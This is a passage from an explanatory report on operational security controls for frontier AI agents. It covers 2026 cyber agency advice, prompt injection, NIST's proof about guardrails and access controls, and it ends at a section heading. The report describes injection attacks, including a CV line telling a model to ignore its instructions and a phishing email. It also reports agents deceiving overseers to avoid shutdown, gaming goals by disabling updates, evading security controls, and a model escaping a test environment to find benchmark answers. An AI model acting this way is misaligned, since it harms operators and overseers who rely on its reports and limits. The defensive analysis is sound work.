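# Operational security controls for frontier AI systems, and how they differ from safety built into the model

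## Who runs frontier AI systems and what the cyber agencies ask of them

Operational security controls are the measures an organisation takes around a computer system to keep intruders out and limit the damage when something goes wrong, such as restricting which accounts can reach the system, recording what it does, installing software updates and vetting suppliers. An organisation that runs a frontier AI system needs these controls as it would for any other software. It also relies on protections that the company that trained the AI model built into the model's behaviour. For example, the model may refuse to help plan a burglary. The organisation running the system controls its own accounts and records, but it usually has no say in how the model was trained to refuse such requests. Over 2026, national cyber security agencies, including those of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore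 and the United States, repeatedly published advice about frontier AI. To use this advice, an organisation first has to know which of these protections it can change itself.

### Models, agents and the organisations behind them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), defines frontier models as "the most recent advanced AI models available", and the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory* (2026) defines them as "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available". Neither definition sets a threshold for size, cost or test scores, so the models covered change from month to month. In April 2026, several agencies were reacting to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. When the agencies of five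 countries issued a joint warning in late June, the news site CyberScoop gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak as examples.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, warned that cheap open-weight models can also find many of the software flaws Mythos found, as iTnews reported in *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model.

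A model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains a model and usually sells access to it. An operator is an organisation that runs an AI system for its own work or for customers. Some operators rent access, as a hospital does when it pays OpenAI for a system to draft letters. Their software sends each request over the internet to the provider's servers, which return an answer. Others, such as a ministry with a downloaded open-weight model, host the model on their own machines. Anthropic is both provider and operator when it uses its own models in-house. Operators often buy their system from a vendor, a company that builds a product on another company's model.

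Some of these systems are AI agents, in which a model plans and takes actions through software tools, often without a person approving each step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint guide by six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), describes an agent as a large language model connected to tools it can operate, outside sources of data, a memory and a planning routine. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the six, announced the guide on 1 May (CISA, 2026). An agent's goal may be as loose as "minimise downtime for this server", and some agents can create further agents to handle part of a job. An agent's error may do direct damage, such as deleting a file, whereas somebody may notice a chatbot's error on the screen before it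 does harm.

The agencies give an imagined example in which a company sets up an agent to install security patches and, to make the job easy, lets it change files anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious employee with no special privileges asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both.

Engineers call the code around a model its scaffolding or harness. ASD published an update on harnesses on 13 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation. Anthropic expects scaffolding to become what distinguishes the dangerous attackers. It bases this on a cyber espionage campaign that it reported disrupting in November 2025. The attackers used about as many techniques as Anthropic sees from medium-risk actors, yet the campaign got the maximum risk score of 100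 because an AI agent was orchestrating them. One campaign is weak evidence for a forecast, but what a model can do in practice does depend on what somebody has connected it to, whether the operator is an attacker or legitimate.

### Three layers of protection

Three kinds of measure could have saved the firewall logs, and they belong to different people.

A model-level safety measure is a change to the model's behaviour made through training. For example, the provider might train the model on simulated attacks until it refuses a request to destroy records that has been added to a routine job. The trained behaviour stays with the model wherever it runs, and only whoever trains the model can change it. An operator that rents access can test the model, complain to the provider or switch to another model, and some providers sell limited further training on their own terms. Otherwise, the operator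 has to trust the provider's work. An operator that hosts an open-weight model can retrain it, but so can anyone else who downloads it, including people who want to remove the refusals.

A runtime safeguard is a check that the provider runs around the model while people are using it, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a ban on abusive accounts. Anthropic could act against the espionage campaign because requests pass through the provider's servers, where the provider can spot misuse and cut the user off. A runtime safeguard would probably not have saved the logs, because tidying log files is ordinary maintenance and a provider can't know which employees of another company may ask for it. Only the provider can change its runtime safeguards, and the operator has to trust that they work, often without seeing the rules. These safeguards also don't apply when the model runs outside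 the provider's servers. That may be part of the appeal of open models to criminals, who often combine them with automated attack tools or buy commercial access from illegal resellers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

An operating control is a measure the operator applies to the system's surroundings. For example, the operator can remove an agent's permission to alter logs, so that an attempt to delete them fails however the model interprets the request. The model's provider cannot do this because it has no access to the operator's file system. The operator's customers, whose data the agent may handle, have to take these controls on trust. If the agent is a vendor's hosted product, the vendor also manages some of the controls, and the operator can change only the settings the vendor exposes.

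Which layer a measure belongs to depends on who runs it as well as on the technique. A filter that screens for hostile instructions is a runtime safeguard when the provider runs it and an operating control when the operator does. This matters in practice because whoever runs the filter can tune it, reads its alerts and knows when it is switched off. An operator that hosts its own model starts with no runtime safeguards and has to build any filter it wants.

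Testing a layer that an operator does not control gives it some assurance, but less than control would. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and may even bypass the instructions that configure them. An operator's trial run is therefore imperfect evidence of how the model will behave in service. When the operator removes a permission, that restriction does not depend on the model behaving as it did in testing.

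### How the joint guide divides the work

The agencies divide their advice in a similar way, though they do not use the three names above. The joint guide groups its recommendations by four stages of an agent's life cycle, and each group opens with a note on who should read it.

The chapter on designing agents is for developers, though the agencies say vendors and operators may want to consult it when sourcing an agent. The chapter on developing agents is for developers and vendors, and operators may use it when choosing a product. The chapters on deploying and operating agents are for vendors and operators, and developers should look at them to make sure their products can support what operators need to do.

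The training advice is all in the chapter on developing. There the agencies recommend training agents in simulated environments, generating hostile examples for them to learn from, and testing for specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its goal while defeating the purpose. In their example, an agent given the task of maximising a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. An operator that rents a model cannot take these steps itself, but it can ask the supplier whether they were taken. The chapters on deploying and operating don't involve retraining the model and instead cover permissions, human approval, records, isolation and resource limits, which the operator can set.

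This is good evidence that the agencies separate building from running. It is weaker evidence that they distinguish three layers, because the provider's runtime safeguards have no chapter of their own and "developer" in the guide means a developer of agents. That developer may be a software firm that rents the model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and could follow only part of the training advice addressed to developers.

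The agencies give some of the same advice for designing and operating systems, including least privilege (giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as needed). The operator can limit each agent's access only if the design allows it. For example, if every agent in a product shares one identity and one password, the operator cannot narrow the access of any single agent.

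The agencies' main recommendation, which applies to all four stages, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The same guide begins by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work, so some organisations were evidently already exceeding these limits when the agencies published their advice. The British agency's shorter summary, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, says that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Before deployment, the operator has to decide who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it, because safety training cannot settle these questions.

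### Running AI and defending against it

Most of what the agencies published about frontier AI in 2026 concerns attackers who use it, rather than how to secure the systems themselves. On 7 April Anthropic described how Mythos had found software flaws that decades of human review had missed. Two days later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice telling businesses, infrastructure operators and government bodies to prepare. Singapore's advisory followed on 15 April. On 23 April New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), gave senior leaders a list of questions to put to their security teams. The UK's agency of the same name then published *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, in which its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to expect a surge of urgent software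 updates as AI exposes old flaws. The post ends with advice to all organisations "irrespective of size", according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws first, in Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) then told business leaders in a joint statement that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. The most recent publication this year is CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). An agentic offensive framework is software that uses AI models to automate the stages of a cyberattack.

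| Date (2026) | Document | Audience | Force | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Australian Signals Directorate, notice on frontier models | Businesses of all sizes, infrastructure, government | Advisory | Defending |
| 15 April | CSA Singapore, advisory | Organisations in general | Advisory | Defending |
| 23 April | New Zealand's NCSC, guidance | Senior leaders and network defenders | Advisory | Defending |
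| 1 May | Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, joint guide on agents | Developers, vendors and operators of AI agents | Advisory | Running AI |
| May | UK NCSC, "patch wave" post | All organisations | Advisory | Defending |
| 10 June | CISA, Binding Operational Directive 26-04 | US federal civilian agencies | Binding | Defending |
| 22 June | Five Eyes cyber security agencies, leaders' statement | Boards and executives | Advisory | Defending |
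| 30 November | CISA, alert on agentic offensive frameworks | Organisations in general | Advisory | Defending |

Seven of the eight are about defending a network, whether or not it contains any AI. An organisation that searched official advice for "frontier AI" to learn how to run its own system safely would mostly find advice on network defence. It still needs that advice, because attackers can target the servers, passwords and staff accounts around an AI system like any others, and an agent gives them another way in. The joint guide describes an agent that reads incoming email and downloads malware because an attacker hid instructions in a phishing message. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows hostile instructions in the material it reads as if they came from its user.

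A security team that buys an AI tool to keep up with attackers also becomes an operator and takes on an operator's problems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in its May guidance for security chiefs that badly governed AI systems can open new attack paths through excessive access, reliance on untrusted inputs or automated actions without adequate safeguards.

The defensive advice is meant for everyone because automation has made small and unusual organisations worth attacking too. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, makes this argument in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Skilled human attackers used to be scarce and went after valuable targets, so these organisations faced only generic automated scanning. Agents cost little to run and can search anyone's forgotten subdomains and old code. The Swiss and Irish agencies published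 similar advice in the weeks before CISA's alert.

The evidence behind these warnings improved between April and November. The April documents rely on Anthropic's account of its own model, and the Australian and New Zealand agencies attribute the claims to the company. Singapore wrote at the time that it had no indications of anyone misusing such capabilities. CyberScoop pointed out that the Five Eyes leaders cited no intelligence for their estimate of "months". By November, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure organisations, although it gave no count and did not describe the outcomes. Singapore's and CISA's statements are not quite about the same thing, since the frameworks often run on open models well short of the frontier, but that difference should not reassure defenders much.

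### What is compulsory

Directive 26-04 is the only order among the eight. CISA states that federal agencies must comply with directives of this type, but that the directives don't apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence community. CISA gives AI as one reason for the directive, because attackers who use it may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attack. The directive's deadlines depend on how exposed a system is and how dangerous the flaw is.

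The directive does not cover private companies, but it can affect them through their government customers. It does not apply to federal contractors, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, but CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with firms that support or operate agency systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, made its own matching rules on vulnerabilities mandatory by 7 December 2026. A company that sells AI to the US government through an approved cloud service would have to meet those rules.

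Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued advisory 001-2026 under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the government's security rulebook, and announced that government entities "must ensure they are appropriately protected". The iTnews article *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* called the advisory mandatory, but the department's *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* describes such advisories as "guidance products" that help entities implement the framework. The framework itself is compulsory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are broadly the federal departments and agencies, according to the department's *Entities that must follow the PSPF*. For government-owned companies, following it is better practice rather than a requirement, and private firms that handle classified information may have to agree to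 parts of it. An Australian department that ignored the advisory would therefore be in breach only if it also fell short of the framework, which, iTnews reports, already sets a required level for patching applications.

New Zealand's NCSC adapted the Australian advisory for its own government agencies on 4 June in *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026). As in Australia, the obligations come from underlying standards. Agencies under the mandate of the government's chief information security officer will have to implement ten Minimum Cyber Security Standards, which other bodies are welcome to adopt.

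Singapore has gone beyond the general advice in its April advisory. The government has directed operators of critical infrastructure and telecommunications networks to strengthen their cyber security because sophisticated hacking groups are increasingly adopting frontier models, according to MLex's *Singapore mobilizes whole-of-country response to frontier AI cyber threats*. The direction's legal force depends on the power the government used. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring new sectors under regulation and give ministers powers to act, but it was still a bill in November, according to the trade body techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

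Unlike all of these, the European Union has a law specifically about AI systems. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models, to protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them with an appropriate level of cyber security. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign people to oversee them, to monitor their operation and to keep the logs. Like the joint guide, the Act separates the responsibilities of developers and operators. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so an operator has to check the current timetable to see whether Articles 15 and 26 already apply.

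Outside the EU, the compulsory measures in this group concern patching and general security standards, and none requires an operator to limit what an AI agent can access. The joint guide gives the most detailed official advice on limiting that access, but operators are not legally required to follow it.

### Why the agencies treat AI security as cyber security

In their joint guide, the agencies ask organisations to handle AI security within their established cyber security frameworks rather than set up a separate function with its own rules. They reason that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" that run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and connect to other digital services, so they face many of the threats that any IT system faces. As organisations build AI into more of their processes, AI risk also gets harder to separate from other risk. Using one framework lets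 an organisation apply principles with a track record, such as defence in depth, which means overlapping several protections so that the failure of one does not by itself compromise the system. The agencies think this matters most for AI agents, because autonomy can amplify an ordinary security weakness.

In one of their examples, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. In the audit log, these actions look like the trusted agent's normal work. Security engineers have long called this pattern, in which a trusted program misuses its authority on somebody else's behalf, the "confused deputy". The program here is a language model, but giving a program too much access and not reviewing it is an old mistake.

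Data on real attacks support this. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the British agency's annual review found that no use of AI it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Most successful attacks among its 337 incidents exploited familiar weaknesses. CISA likewise found that agentic frameworks add speed and scale to attacks without changing attackers' techniques or targets. These findings concern attackers who use AI and offer little evidence about attacks on an organisation's own AI systems. Unlike conventional software, those systems have a component that reads instructions and data as the same stream of text, which prompt injection exploits.

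The agencies concede in the joint guide that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. Agents can act faster than people can watch them, and can respond differently to the same request. Security tools and standards for agents are immature, and gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. The agencies' case for a single framework is therefore more convincing about who should manage an agent's accounts, logs and incidents (the team that already manages the organisation's) than about whether that team's existing tools will be enough. Until the methods mature, the agencies want operators to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and the ability to undo an agent's actions over efficiency.

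## What safety training gives an operator and where it stops

The agencies ask operators to expect surprises from AI agents, even though providers work hard to train them to behave well. Both the warning and the training make sense given how a language model works. It reads the text so far, estimates how likely each possible next token is (a token is a fragment of text, about four characters long on average), picks one and repeats. Safety training changes those likelihoods, making a refusal more likely after some requests and a helpful answer more likely after others, but it does not install a rule that the software must check before it acts.

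Providers rely mainly on four measures. They remove dangerous material from the training data, and they train models to refuse harmful requests, to rank instructions by who gave them, and to withstand hostile text planted in what they read. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats data-level and model-level mitigations separately. For an operator, both are model-level safety measures because the provider applies them before the operator uses the model.

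### Refusing harmful requests

A model first learns from an enormous body of text, some of which covers burglary, poisons and fraud. The provider then shows it example conversations in which an assistant refuses dangerous requests, and adjusts the model to imitate them. Next, people or another AI model compare several answers to the same request, and the provider adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Most of the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. The training changes how readily the model uses it, so unusual wording can sometimes bring it out again.

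It is also hard to decide what a model should refuse. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". The person asking might want a history lesson, an academic discussion or attack instructions. Refusing all three would make the model of little use to a bank's security team, but answering all three would also help thieves. The provider chooses one balance for all its customers, and each operator inherits it.

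Models differ a lot in what they will refuse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out offensive cyber operations. It was also less capable than its American rivals, reaching step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. An operator can therefore learn little from a model's capability ranking about what it will refuse.

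### Ranking instructions by source

An AI system reads the provider's rules, the operator's standing instructions, the user's requests, and any documents, emails and web pages the task brings in. Providers train the model to give these sources different weight by rewarding it for following the higher-ranked source when two conflict.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the British NCSC's technical director for platforms research, describes the kind of case this training is for. A recruiter asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. A model that ranks its sources well scores the CV and ignores the hidden line.

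This training makes the model more likely to follow the operator's instructions over a stranger's. It does nothing when the harmful request comes from someone entitled to give instructions. The malicious employee who asked the patching agent to clean up the firewall logs was an ordinary user making a routine request. Unless the operator had written an instruction about logs, the agent had no higher-ranked rule to follow.

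### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, the provider collects or generates hostile inputs, runs the model on them, identifies which ones succeed, and trains the model to respond properly to those and similar inputs. The provider then looks for new attacks against the improved model and repeats the process. Vassilev expects this to help because prompts that worked before an update may fail after it.

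Safety training works best on attacks similar to its training examples. David C warns against filters that block known phrases because there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. A trained model handles rewording better than a list of banned phrases because it learns patterns as well as words, but attackers can still try something unlike the training examples.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

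Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove the skills needed to carry them out. Providers can also try to prevent the model from acquiring those skills by leaving the relevant material out of its training. This matters most for open-weight models, because people who retrain one to remove its refusals would still have to teach it the missing skills.

Moonshot published an unusually clear test of the idea in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as later training grew, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. The skill came partly from security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage between initial training and final shaping. The rest came from security exercises in reinforcement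 learning, in which the model practises tasks and successful attempts shape its later behaviour. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then used its own test to measure the effect of cutting the model's hacking skills. Each task gave the model the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a compiled copy, a short hint and a recently disclosed flaw. To pass, the model had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the usual protections switched on. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3%.

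The table lists these results alongside scores on two other exploit-writing tests, which come from ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights. A dash means the reports give no score.

| Model | Moonshot's test (%) | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5 | – | – |
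| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100 | 42.4 |

The removal had a real but small effect. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the 57 points that the extra training had added to K3's score. One likely reason is that writing an exploit uses the same skills as debugging, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Another is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so the removal could not affect what K3 already knew.

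The cuts appear to have reduced the model's ordinary usefulness only modestly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Measuring the reduction directly would require a coding score for the version without the cuts. The cuts also make the model less useful to defenders, who use the same skill to find flaws in their own software.

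How dangerous the remaining skill appears depends on the benchmark. The same model that solved 81% of Moonshot's tasks scored 20.7 on ExploitGym. *Closing in on Mythos 5*, by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, places the model only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. On ExploitBench, the model trails the three American models in the table by 8 to 25 points.

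Moonshot had a narrower goal than making the model harmless. The company said it aimed not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported. The cuts mattered by that standard, because K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's test without them but scored below it with them. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. The title suggests that the developers may be responding to regulators as well as to the danger itself.

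### How well models resist prompt injection

A published resistance rate, such as 99% of injection attempts, describes a particular set of attacks, number of tries and definition of success. An attacker who can try again has better odds than that figure suggests. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − 0.99^k, or about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent. Resending the same failed text may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

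Attackers adapt, and defenses perform poorly against those who do. Vassilev cites a 2025 finding by Zou and colleagues that prompt-based attacks on agents built on language models almost always succeeded. Providers have since replaced their models, so the result doesn't measure today's best. But it shows how badly a system can fail against skilled attackers, which testing with a fixed list of old attacks would not reveal.

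An operator comparing providers' attack success rates should ask how many tries the attackers had and whether they could see the model's responses between tries. It should also ask whether success meant that the model said something wrong or that an agent carried out the attacker's instruction. The operator also needs to know whether the provider's runtime safeguards were on during the test, because if they were, the rate does not apply to a downloaded copy of the model.

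### The NCSC's argument that injection may never go away

David C's post, which the NCSC published in December 2025, explains why better training may never fully prevent prompt injection. He compares prompt injection with an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into such a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never treats the text as a command.

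A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in separation between them. Developers can label a stranger's email as data, and David C notes that this makes injection harder, but the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence. He sees training the model to prioritise instructions as another attempt to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. He concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

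This argument rests on how current models work, and David C presents it as likely rather than certain. A future design that kept instructions and data in truly separate channels would weaken it. The argument also doesn't establish how often injection would succeed. Training could make injection rare without making it impossible, and that is enough for some uses. David C allows for this when he advises organisations to reduce the risk and its impact, and says that a language model may be a bad fit for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

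SQL injection took a long time to bring under control, even though a complete fix was available. Attackers knew the technique in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and website developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of compromises and leaks. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as organisations add language models to most of their applications.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

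On 9 June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist there, had published a proof that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof adapts the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

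Vassilev models a guardrail as a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof establishes it. He first assumes that prompts can be any length. The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite, since an attacker can lengthen any forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.

For any number *n*, the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts *x*, because there are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. If the checker could prove the statement for one forbidden prompt, someone could write a program that searches through all the forbidden prompts and all the possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The only part of this program that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which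 takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down (about 20 bits for a million). For a large enough *n*, the search program is therefore shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. Because of this contradiction, the checker cannot prove the statement for any forbidden prompt when *n* is large enough, although it is true for infinitely many of them.

The theorem does not establish Vassilev's claim that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is dangerous. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the shortest program that would print it. The claim also holds only for systems that answer a wide range of requests, since a system that rejected every prompt would be useless but impossible to evade. Vassilev supports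 the claim better with a separate argument that human language is so ambiguous that attackers have effectively limitless ways to disguise what they want. This observation about language is persuasive, but it does not prove the claim.

Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. The limit makes the set of possible prompts finite, so a developer could in principle check them all. Vassilev makes the good practical objection that there are not enough resources on Earth to do so. The proof then splits into two cases. In one, the statement about program length is false, so the checker is right not to prove it, and the case reveals no weakness in the guardrail.

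Controls such as file permissions never have to judge what a prompt means. Vassilev, who defines guardrails broadly enough to include access rules, approval steps and audit trails, therefore overstated the risk to such controls when telling NIST that some prompt could potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system.

The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed or what they cost, and it does not show attackers how to find one. Vassilev still recommends that organisations employ red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses first), keep updating their guardrails against what those teams find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an attack works. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Operators who rent a model depend on the provider for most of the updating, but they are largely responsible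 for limiting the damage.

### What an operator cannot count on

Safety training makes unsafe behavior less likely but doesn't rule it out, and an agent may act thousands of times a day. The same model can handle the same request well in one run and badly in the next, because it samples each token from a range of likely ones. A model that has passed every test may therefore still fail later, whereas removing a permission restricts the model in every run.

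Operators also have no way to inspect what the training achieved. A customer who rents access sees only the replies. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model has all the parameters, 2.8 trillion of them for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but cannot tell from them whether the model will refuse a given request. Developers are often in a similar position. Moonshot trained its model for a different purpose, then learned how well it could hack by measuring it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say in their guide that complex models can develop capabilities nobody programmed, which makes it difficult to assess the security risks fully before deployment.

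Finally, training affects only the models that received it. A model's refusals do not protect its operator from attackers who use a different model. Hackers using a DeepSeek model attacked organisations in 14 countries, according to researchers cited by Ding and Anderson. Someone who finds K3.1 Pro too limited can choose DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which did better on Moonshot's test. Hardware requirements slow some attackers down, since even when compressed, K3.1 Pro's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to ITHome, far beyond an ordinary home computer. But developers cannot recall downloaded models, so later safeguards will not reach those copies.

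The same limit applies inside an organisation. An operator that switches to a cheaper model, or lets an agent hand part of a job to a different model, also changes the safety training it relies on. The permissions it has set stay the same, but its earlier tests of refusals and resistance to prompt injection no longer apply.

### Harms that permissions do not catch

Permissions govern which files, accounts and tools a system can reach, so they do little to prevent it from giving a dangerous answer to an authorised person. Suppose a laboratory gives its staff a chatbot with no tools, and one of them asks how to make a nerve agent. No access rule would block the answer, because the employee is allowed to use the chatbot and the chatbot is allowed to reply with text. A filter on the output might catch the answer, but the filter also has to judge meaning, usually with another trained model. Whether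 the chatbot answers at all depends first on its training.

Sabotage by an agent working within its permissions is harder still. The joint guide warns that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal vulnerabilities it discovers. An agent that reviews code, for example, needs to read the code and write a report. If it finds a serious flaw and leaves it out of the report, it has used only the access it needed, and the log shows a completed review. A second reviewer might find the flaw, but adding one would undo much of the labour saving. Without one, the operator depends on the provider having trained a model that reports what it finds.

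Training matters even where permissions apply, because a capable model may look for a way around them. A model that is not trying to get out is much easier to contain. According to Ding and Anderson, Anthropic and OpenAI reported incidents over the summer in which their models evaded security controls and attacked third-party websites. Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

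The operator can also be the source of the harm. A company that wants to use an AI system for fraud will not set permissions that prevent it. If the company rents the model, the provider's runtime safeguards may stop it. If it hosts an open-weight model, the only obstacles in the system itself are the model's refusals, which the company can train away, and any gaps the developer left in the model's knowledge.

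## Limiting what the AI system can reach and do

Access controls limit what an agent can do, whatever its safety training leads it to try. An agent acts by sending requests to other software, for example to open a file or cancel a booking, and the operator can check each request before the software carries it out. The joint guide spreads its advice on these checks across all four stages of an agent's life, but the checks are easiest to follow in the order they apply to a single request.

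### Identity, credentials and permission

Organisations often connect an agent to their systems with an API key (a secret string that lets one program use another) that it shares with other programs. The security company Gravitee surveyed more than 900 technical specialists and found that nearly half of teams rely on shared keys, according to *Ville träna klockan sju*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS. If five agents share a key, nobody can later tell which one changed a record.

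The agencies want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity. The agent's software holds a private key that it never sends to anyone. When it contacts a service, the service replies with a fresh random value, the agent's software signs that value with the key, and the service checks the signature against a public certificate. An impostor cannot reuse an old signature because the next value will be different. The agencies recommend mutual TLS, a form of ordinary web encryption in which both ends prove who they are. The operator keeps a registry of approved agents, refuses any key that is not in it, and regularly compares the registry with the agents actually running. These controls establish only which agent is making a request, so an agent manipulated by a hostile email would still pass the checks because it has the right key.

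An agent's credentials determine what it may do. The agencies advise operators to replace permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job ends, and to issue powerful credentials only when the agent needs them. A patching agent might receive permission to write to the software folders of 200 laptops until 3 a.m., so a credential stolen at 4 a.m. would be useless. An agent can still do a lot of damage during the job, so limiting which folders it can write to matters more than the expiry time.

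Services should also check permission at every call. In one of the agencies' examples, a company's agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds another firm's scheduling component, gives it broad access at start-up and never rechecks it. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the old approval, and the attacker reaches sensitive account functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a central policy service that decides on each request. The operator then has to decide what happens when that service fails. Stopping the agents is the safe choice, but then one fault can halt all of them.

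### Tools, isolation and outgoing connections

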